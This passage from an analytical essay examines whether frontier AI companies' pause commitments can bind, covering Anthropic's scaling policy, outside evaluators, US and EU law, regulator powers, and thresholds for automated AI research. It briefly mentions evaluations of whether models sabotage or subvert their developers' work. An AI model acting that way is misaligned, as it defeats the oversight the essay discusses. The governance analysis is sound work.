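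The result would be different if each had promised to wait until it had evidence that the other was careless. Karnofsky opposes promising to pause whenever evidence about competitors is missing, because a company could end up in a very expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea. But someone has to bear the risk of missing information. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. So if Anthropic knows nothing about its rivals, it now keeps the weaker safeguards, where the old rule would have kept the strong ones.

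Better verification would help. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic could show that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, it would say so publicly and privately offer any sensitive evidence to the relevant parties. He thinks promises like Anthropic's would have a significant effect if every relevant company made them.

In September Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Outlook India reports that Altman said OpenAI would do so as well. These evaluators could confirm to a rival that a company's safeguards met an agreed standard without revealing how the safeguards worked. But if even one company refused evaluators, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards might still not apply. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult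 and will need government support.

Even with verification, two companies that each promise to pause only when the other does can keep their promises by both continuing, as well as by both pausing. For a pause to start, one of them has to go first, or they have to agree on a date.

### Whether standards sink together

Mowshowitz is harsher about these conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first". A company that measures itself against its rivals can lower its standards whenever they lower theirs, and the rivals can then do the same in response.

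Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the other's latest one. If they take turns and use the full allowance each time, the eighth release will be more than twice as risky as the model they started from, though neither company will have broken its rule. The Frontier Model Forum has warned about this process, which it calls "risk creep".

Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparing the risk from its own models with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each company can regard the risk from its rivals as unavoidable because it doesn't control them. But if every company reasons this way, they will treat the whole industry's risk as unavoidable, even though they could reduce it by acting together.

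Anthropic has partly limited this danger. It promises to keep its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and its promise to match competitors' safeguards can only raise its own. Its board must also approve any decision to proceed that relies mainly on marginal risk. These limits set a minimum for today's safeguards, but they do much less to ensure that safeguards improve as models become more dangerous, which was the purpose of the old pledge.

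The larger risk may be that other companies copy only part of version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding risk reports or public safety goals. Karnofsky hopes that they will adopt the whole approach. The policy doesn't force anyone to write a good report, but he expects outsiders to compare the companies' reports and put pressure on those with poor ones.

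Comparison can also raise standards. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a report. A long pause is a much larger sacrifice, and many of the same recruits might prefer a company that was still building.

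## The case that only outside enforcement makes a pause binding

The outside panel that declared when a model was over the limit did more to bind the invented company Alder than the word "will" did. Some people conclude that a pause is binding only if somebody outside the company can impose it. On this view, the wording of Anthropic's policy matters less than its critics and defenders suppose, because executives can interpret a strict clause loosely and the board can rewrite it.

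Anthropic partly agrees. In its policy, it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argues that one company's defection could put the public at risk, however careful the others were.

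*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Somebody independent must be able to see what a company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. The US Food and Drug Administration passes this test for medical devices that use AI, because it examines them before sale, hears objections in advisory committees and can withdraw its authorisation. Most checks on frontier AI companies let somebody see part of what the company does, and some require it to explain itself, but very few let anybody stop it.

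### Approval inside the company

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether it does. The two officers probably make that judgment themselves, which gives them some control over whether they need approval.

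The scaling officer approves models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it, which is an unusual combination of jobs for one person. To offset this, Anthropic lets staff complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. At least 200 employees also see each risk report without redactions, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading.

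The trust may have more influence than its role in this procedure suggests. Anthropic gave it the power to choose a majority of the company's directors, so trustees who thought the company should pause could appoint directors who agreed. But replacing directors takes time, and a dangerous model might be in use before the new ones had met.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but executives decide. In its November account of its safety reviews, OpenAI writes that decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves it unclear whether staff have to consult it. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has more power. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for its October 2025 restructuring, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk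 thresholds would allow the release.

On paper, OpenAI's committee can stop a release for any safety reason, while Anthropic's trust can block only one kind of argument for continuing. This difference doesn't come from the verbs in the two companies' pause clauses. But the committee is part of the organisation it oversees and relies on OpenAI's staff for its evidence. If executives don't tell the committee about a worrying test result, it has no reason to stop the release.

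### Outsiders who can look but not stop

Anthropic must obtain an external review only for a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model, and it has not yet found that any model qualifies. The chief executive, the scaling officer, the board and the trust can each declare the redactions significant. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review in other cases, but Anthropic may keep that review private.

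The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't be related to Anthropic's staff, romantically involved with them or living with them. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish criticism of the report or of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

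The reviewers still can't veto anything, and their comments may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later. Earlier reviews would help even without a veto, because directors would find it harder to approve a report after reading an expert's objections to it.

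Embedded evaluators get much closer to the work. Amodei's September proposal would give them employee-like access, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

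Apollo's terms give an outsider access to OpenAI but limit what it can publish. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether training has given models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether any model has attempted this during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

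These terms give less access than Sam Altman promised in September. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reposts an NPR report, quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

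An evaluator with access to computing records could nonetheless confirm that a company had stopped training a model, or find that a model had met the condition for a pause. The company would still decide what to do next. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle on and publish the measures they are committing to.

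The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, spreads this kind of oversight more widely. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

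The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei described it as only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply while their auditors applied different standards. The board committee has to make sure the company fixes any problems the auditors find, but the four layers don't include a duty to stop work until they are fixed.

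On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. The committee is the part of the accord best placed to order a pause, but "aim to" is a step below "will" on Zhu's scale of verbs.

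Newsday (2026) reported on an executive order under which federal officials can spend up to a month checking a leading AI model for dangers to national security before its developer releases it. A month's wait would amount to a short pause if it were compulsory, but participation is voluntary.

### What the laws require

Hubinger's defence of the first pause clauses relied on governments turning them into regulation. This has partly happened. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But the American laws mostly make companies keep the promises they choose to write down, and don't add a stopping rule.

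| Law or code | Must a company follow its own framework? | Must it ever stop? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | Only if its framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Only if its framework requires it | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

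Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law doesn't specify what the company must decide. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines, and the law gives no official the power to halt a model.

New York's legislature came closer to a stopping rule in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

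The EU's code is firmer because its condition for proceeding is binding and covers development as well as release. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, such as withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them itself, subject to questions from the EU's AI Office. Signing is also optional, and Meta declined.

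Suppose a company's framework says only that it "may pause" if a model seems dangerous, and the company continues with a model that its own staff consider dangerous. In California, continuing doesn't breach the clause, though the company might have breached another part of the framework, for instance by skipping a test it had promised to run. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the company announced that it had carefully considered a pause, and internal messages showed that nobody had discussed one, the attorney general might have a case. The state could then fine the company for the false statement, but the model would stay in use.

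The same clause would matter less in Europe. The EU's code of practice has its own stopping rule, so a signatory that found the risk unacceptable would have to act regardless of its framework's wording. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Among the checks now in force, this comes closest to an outside power to stop a frontier developer. But it applies to models on the European market, and the act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would probably struggle to stop a training run in California.

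The American approach can also discourage firm promises. A developer that writes "we will halt training" risks a fine if it doesn't, but one that writes "we may halt training" does not, so a cautious lawyer would recommend "may". The fines are also small for companies of this size. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, while the maximum fine for one violation in California is $1 million. A company might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and the documents it would make public.

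Anthropic's promises to delay may fall outside the California law. They appear in an appendix to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. To comply with SB 53, the company wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If that is the framework the law refers to, the state can fine Anthropic for breaking it, but perhaps not for breaking a promise that appears only in the policy. A prosecutor could argue that the two documents together describe how Anthropic manages risk, and a court would have to decide. The ban on misleading statements is broader and might cover the policy either way.

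Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the two documents as evidence that Anthropic will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". But a company could also reasonably want separate documents for such different scales of harm. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while Anthropic's policy is mainly about existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Either way, the text that discusses pausing is not the one the state can most clearly enforce.

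Changes to the compliance document are also harder to track. Zhu found that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the first three are no longer on the document's portal. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's description of the changes against the old text.

### Giving a regulator the power to stop work

Several proposals would let a government stop a company whatever its framework says. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July with four cosponsors. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch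 Act, would require companies to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, which would make an order to stop easier to carry out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed about whether outsiders should have this power. In June 2026 they published proposals eight days apart. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

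In November, Amodei extended the idea from release to training in an outline for legislation with five principles. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

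Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that, under this last principle, safety standards would rise with a model's abilities. If a model reached a given level without meeting the matching standard, the authorities could halt its training or deployment. This closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures fell behind its ability to scale. The main differences are that a regulator would decide whether the condition held and that Anthropic's rivals would be under the same rule.

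The speed limit works differently from any of the companies' pause clauses. Amodei suggests that after training a significantly more capable model, a developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. The pause would start automatically, so nobody would have to conclude that the model was dangerous, although somebody would have to judge whether it was significantly more capable. The pause would also be narrow, since the company could still sell the model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work.

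On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to prove they have sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability limit. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, so a regulator that relied on them would have to trust OpenAI.

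Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts anyone can write the requirement so that an unwilling company can't game it. He also notes that the leading companies already test their models, so making tests compulsory achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar's reply to the essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

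None of this is likely to become federal law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. A federal law could also weaken the state ones. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would impose binding duties on large developers but override state laws on AI development for three years. Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

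### Mistakes and misuse by the regulator

A regulator with the power to block models will sometimes block safe ones. Suppose it examines 40 models, of which two are dangerous. Its tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10 per cent of safe ones. On average it will block 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models it blocks will be safe, and companies would be right to complain. The policy could still be worthwhile if a mistaken block meant a few months' delay and a dangerous release could mean a catastrophe.

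The opposite mistake, approving a dangerous model, may be worse. In the same example, the regulator does this about once in every 200 models it examines. Such a model would go on sale with the government's approval, and the company might feel less responsible for it. Amodei's answer is to keep ordinary liability, so that a company that followed every regulation could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused.

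Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company. He thinks the regulator would be a single point of failure, and that Amodei worries about whether AI will behave well but ignores whether officials will. The objection deserves some weight because an administration that disliked a company could call its next model unsafe, and Anthropic has already been in a public confrontation with the US Department of War. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A right of appeal would also help, provided the model stayed on hold during the appeal. Otherwise, a company could escape most short pauses by going to court.

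Regulators also need people who can judge the evidence, because a legal power to stop training is of little use to an agency that can't tell when to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what would make OpenAI's proposed system work doesn't exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models. Until they exist, a government would have to rely on the companies' experts and tests.

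Amodei has suggested that the US government exempt frontier companies from some antitrust restrictions so that they can agree on safety standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would then be setting the limits for everyone. Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere is a smaller competitor, but the risk is real, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a newcomer. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most newcomers, but they would also leave a small company with a dangerous model unregulated.

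### Competition with China and enforcement across borders

Outside enforcement weakens the main argument for discretion, which is that a company that pauses alone lets careless rivals take the lead. If a regulator can stop all American companies, none of them has to fear losing ground to another. The argument still applies to rivals the regulator can't reach, and most people who make it have China in mind.

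Amodei has put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of that. American companies would lose less of their lead than this, because they could still improve their models in other ways while they waited. But the wait would recur with each major new model, and China would probably not impose one without an agreement.

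He thinks the United States can accept this if it also holds China back. Stanton reports that he wants strong export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better security for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. His case for compulsory pauses at home therefore depends partly on how well those measures work. If Chinese developers found ways around them, pressure to lift the pauses would grow quickly. Trump is already hostile to the idea, and answered the September calls for a slowdown by writing that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

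Laws are also hard to enforce abroad. The EU can keep a model out of Europe but can't easily stop its developer from using it elsewhere. If the United States could block training, a company might try to move the work to a country that couldn't, although American authorities would still have power over its headquarters, its staff and probably its supply of chips. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks the coordination that a real slowdown would require is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggests that governments could instead limit AI companies' access to electricity, water and other resources that data centres need. A government can do that within its own territory without other governments' consent.

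In his September essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Getting rival governments to test models before release would be harder. A shared speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still, and he compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side with a deterrent. He considers an agreement to pause, or to substantially limit the overall pace of AI development, the most difficult.

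Those treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles, often from satellites. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to computing records, and governments that treat AI as a military asset would be reluctant to give it. Without that access, each government would know as little about the other's restraint as Anthropic knows about its competitors' safeguards.

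## Whether a trigger can be defined well enough to bind

A regulator with the power to stop a training run would still need a rule for when to use it, and so would a company that wanted to bind itself. People who want binding triggers think somebody can write a rule worth following. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's current policy, has very little confidence that he could. Much of the dispute over discretionary pauses is about whether such a rule can be written, because a promise to stop at a threshold is worth little if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

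### Rules and discretion in economics

Since the 1970s, economists have argued about a similar choice, mostly over whether central banks should follow a fixed rule or decide each month what seems best. Kydland and Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a bank does better when it is bound by a rule, even though a bank with discretion could always choose to do what the rule requires. The reason is time inconsistency. If people expect the bank to allow inflation later to create jobs, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets more inflation without more jobs. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone would notice a breach, and wanted the rules to be slow to change except in an emergency.

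But a rule can't account for things its writers didn't foresee. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this trade-off for someone who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. This person will also learn things that nobody else can check, such as how badly they need the money this year, so any limit on wasteful spending has to leave room for necessary spending. The best arrangement always requires them to save a minimum amount, and under certain conditions it leaves them free to decide how much more to save.

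The equivalent for an AI company would be a short list of conditions that always require a pause, with freedom to pause in other cases. Whether this is better than complete discretion depends on how good the tests are, how much the company knows beyond the test results, and how much it cares about the harm.

### A worked example

Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous and that releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. A pause causes a loss of 5 units but prevents the harm, because the company uses the time to fix the model. The average loss per model is then 10 units if companies never pause and 5 if they always do.

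An outside body now publishes a fixed test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 30 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 27 of the 90 safe ones. A company that has to pause on every flag will pause 35 times, for a loss of 175 units. It will also release the two dangerous models the test missed, which do 200 units of harm. The total is 375 units, or 3.75 per model.

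In the second case, the company decides for itself whether to pause. It bears the whole loss from a pause but counts only a fifth of the harm from a dangerous release, since most of that harm would fall on other people. It therefore counts a dangerous release as a loss of 20 units, and a pause is worthwhile to it only if the chance of danger is above 25 per cent. Only 8 of the 35 flagged models, about 23 per cent, are dangerous. So even if the company considers each flag and calculates honestly, it never pauses, and the average loss is 10 units, the same as without the test.

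The company may know more than the test shows, though. Suppose its staff have private evidence that flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and only 5 per cent of safe ones. A flagged model has about a 68 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the company does pause. It pauses for 14 models in every 100 and misses one dangerous model for every 200 models it builds. The average loss is 1.2 units, less than a third of the loss under the fixed rule, even though the company still ignores four-fifths of the harm.

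| Arrangement | Share of models paused | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0% | 10 |
| Always pause | 100% | 5 |
| Must pause on every flag from the fixed test | 35% | 3.75 |
| Company decides, using only the fixed test | 0% | 10 |
| Company decides, using good private evidence | 14% | 1.2 |
| Must pause on every flag, and may also pause on good private evidence | 40% | 2.1 |

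The last row is the equivalent of a minimum savings rule, and assumes that the test and the private evidence make their mistakes independently.

Supporters of binding triggers can conclude from this that a rule doesn't need a very good test to be useful. More than three-quarters of the models that the fixed test flags are safe, yet following it still cuts the loss by more than half. A company therefore can't justify ignoring a threshold just because it is crude. Defenders of discretion can answer that most pauses under the rule are unnecessary, and that the rule prevents even a company with excellent evidence from avoiding them.

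The result also depends on how much of the harm the company counts. If it counted a quarter instead of a fifth, it would pause on every flag even without a rule. If it counted less than about 7 per cent, it would carry on even when its private evidence pointed to danger. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of the harm a company counts or how good its evidence is. For the company in the example, complete discretion leads to a loss of 1.2 units if its private evidence is good and 10 if it has only the test. With the mandatory minimum, the losses are 2.1 and 3.75 respectively. An outsider would have to be about 87 per cent sure that the company had the good evidence before complete discretion gave the lower expected loss.

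An independent panel could do better still if it saw the company's private evidence and counted all the harm. It would match the 1.2 when the evidence was good and the 3.75 when it had only the test. This supports letting embedded evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's changing thresholds

The example depends on the assumption that someone can write a fixed test. Anthropic has been trying to define its thresholds since 2023 and has repeatedly changed them.

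Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, which meant predicting how quickly models' abilities would grow. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company considered the resulting risk minimal. It replaced the margin with a requirement for informal estimates because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large the margin should be, though that uncertainty could also have been a reason to choose a larger margin.

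Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold for autonomous replication, measured with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but not automatically require stronger safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for the third safety level. The original threshold is the kind of premature rule Karnofsky warns about. A critic could reply that a company approaching its own limit will always find reasons to think the limit was too strict.

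In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third, on the grounds that thresholds don't naturally come in groups. After Obsolete reported on this, the company pointed out that its policy did describe the abilities that would call for the fourth level. But the 2023 promise had also covered tests that would give warning of those abilities, and the newer policy didn't describe them in the same detail. A binding trigger needs a way to test for an ability as well as a description of it.

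The threshold for automating AI research has caused the most difficulty. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, without waiting to be sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

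Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced a new definition, which required AI to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the first. The July change ruled out another reading, under which steady progress would have counted. Anthropic wants this threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

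Anthropic describes the April change as mostly a clarification, although it acknowledges in its changelog that some of it was substantive. Clearer definitions make a threshold easier to apply, but Anthropic was still deciding what this one meant while its models may have been crossing it.

### Measuring a doubling

A clear definition of a trigger doesn't help much if nobody can measure what it defines. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its argument about automated research partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It thought the report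 alone did not establish that conclusion.

By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed what it calls the early warning threshold.

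METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

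Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Crossing the threshold would not by itself require a pause, since Anthropic's two promises to delay also depend on its competitors.

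Whether a company had to stop on these figures would depend largely on how the trigger was worded. If it had to stop once its best estimate of the speed-up reached two, it could continue with an estimate of 1.9. If it could continue only by showing that the speed-up was below two, it would have to stop, because the confidence interval goes up to 2.8.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the figure comes partly from informal polls. Still, if Anthropic had chosen the other reading of its threshold in the April clarification, it would have struggled to argue that its researchers weren't yet twice as productive.

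METR's findings also matter for the worked example, where the case for discretion relied on good private evidence. Anthropic's private evidence is certainly better than what the public has. It includes scores for three unreleased models, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the private evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are significantly uncertain about it too. For automated research, the company's evidence is probably not nearly good enough to catch 95 per cent of dangerous models with few false alarms.

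Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, but a threshold that only the company and a few evaluators can assess is less binding than one anybody can check.

### A trigger based on task length

Some critics want to replace such definitions with a number that an outside organisation already publishes. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that OpenAI halt development when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. An independent body would decide whether a model had passed that threshold.

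The post objects that a model would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement too late. If the fivefold speed-up has to last six months, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate in that period alone, and the post puts the total at roughly three years. A model can also reach the threshold by being a superhuman research scientist, but OpenAI doesn't define that further or say what counts as a generation of models. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

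METR's measure, the time horizon, is more concrete. METR gives a model software and research tasks of different lengths, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

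The proposed limit is two months because a good researcher might take about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept. According to the proposal, the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a company should commit to something concrete in advance. The company would not set the score itself, and the limit would not change when a rival released a model. The long-run trend is also fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A company could therefore predict roughly when it would reach the limit and prepare safeguards beforehand.

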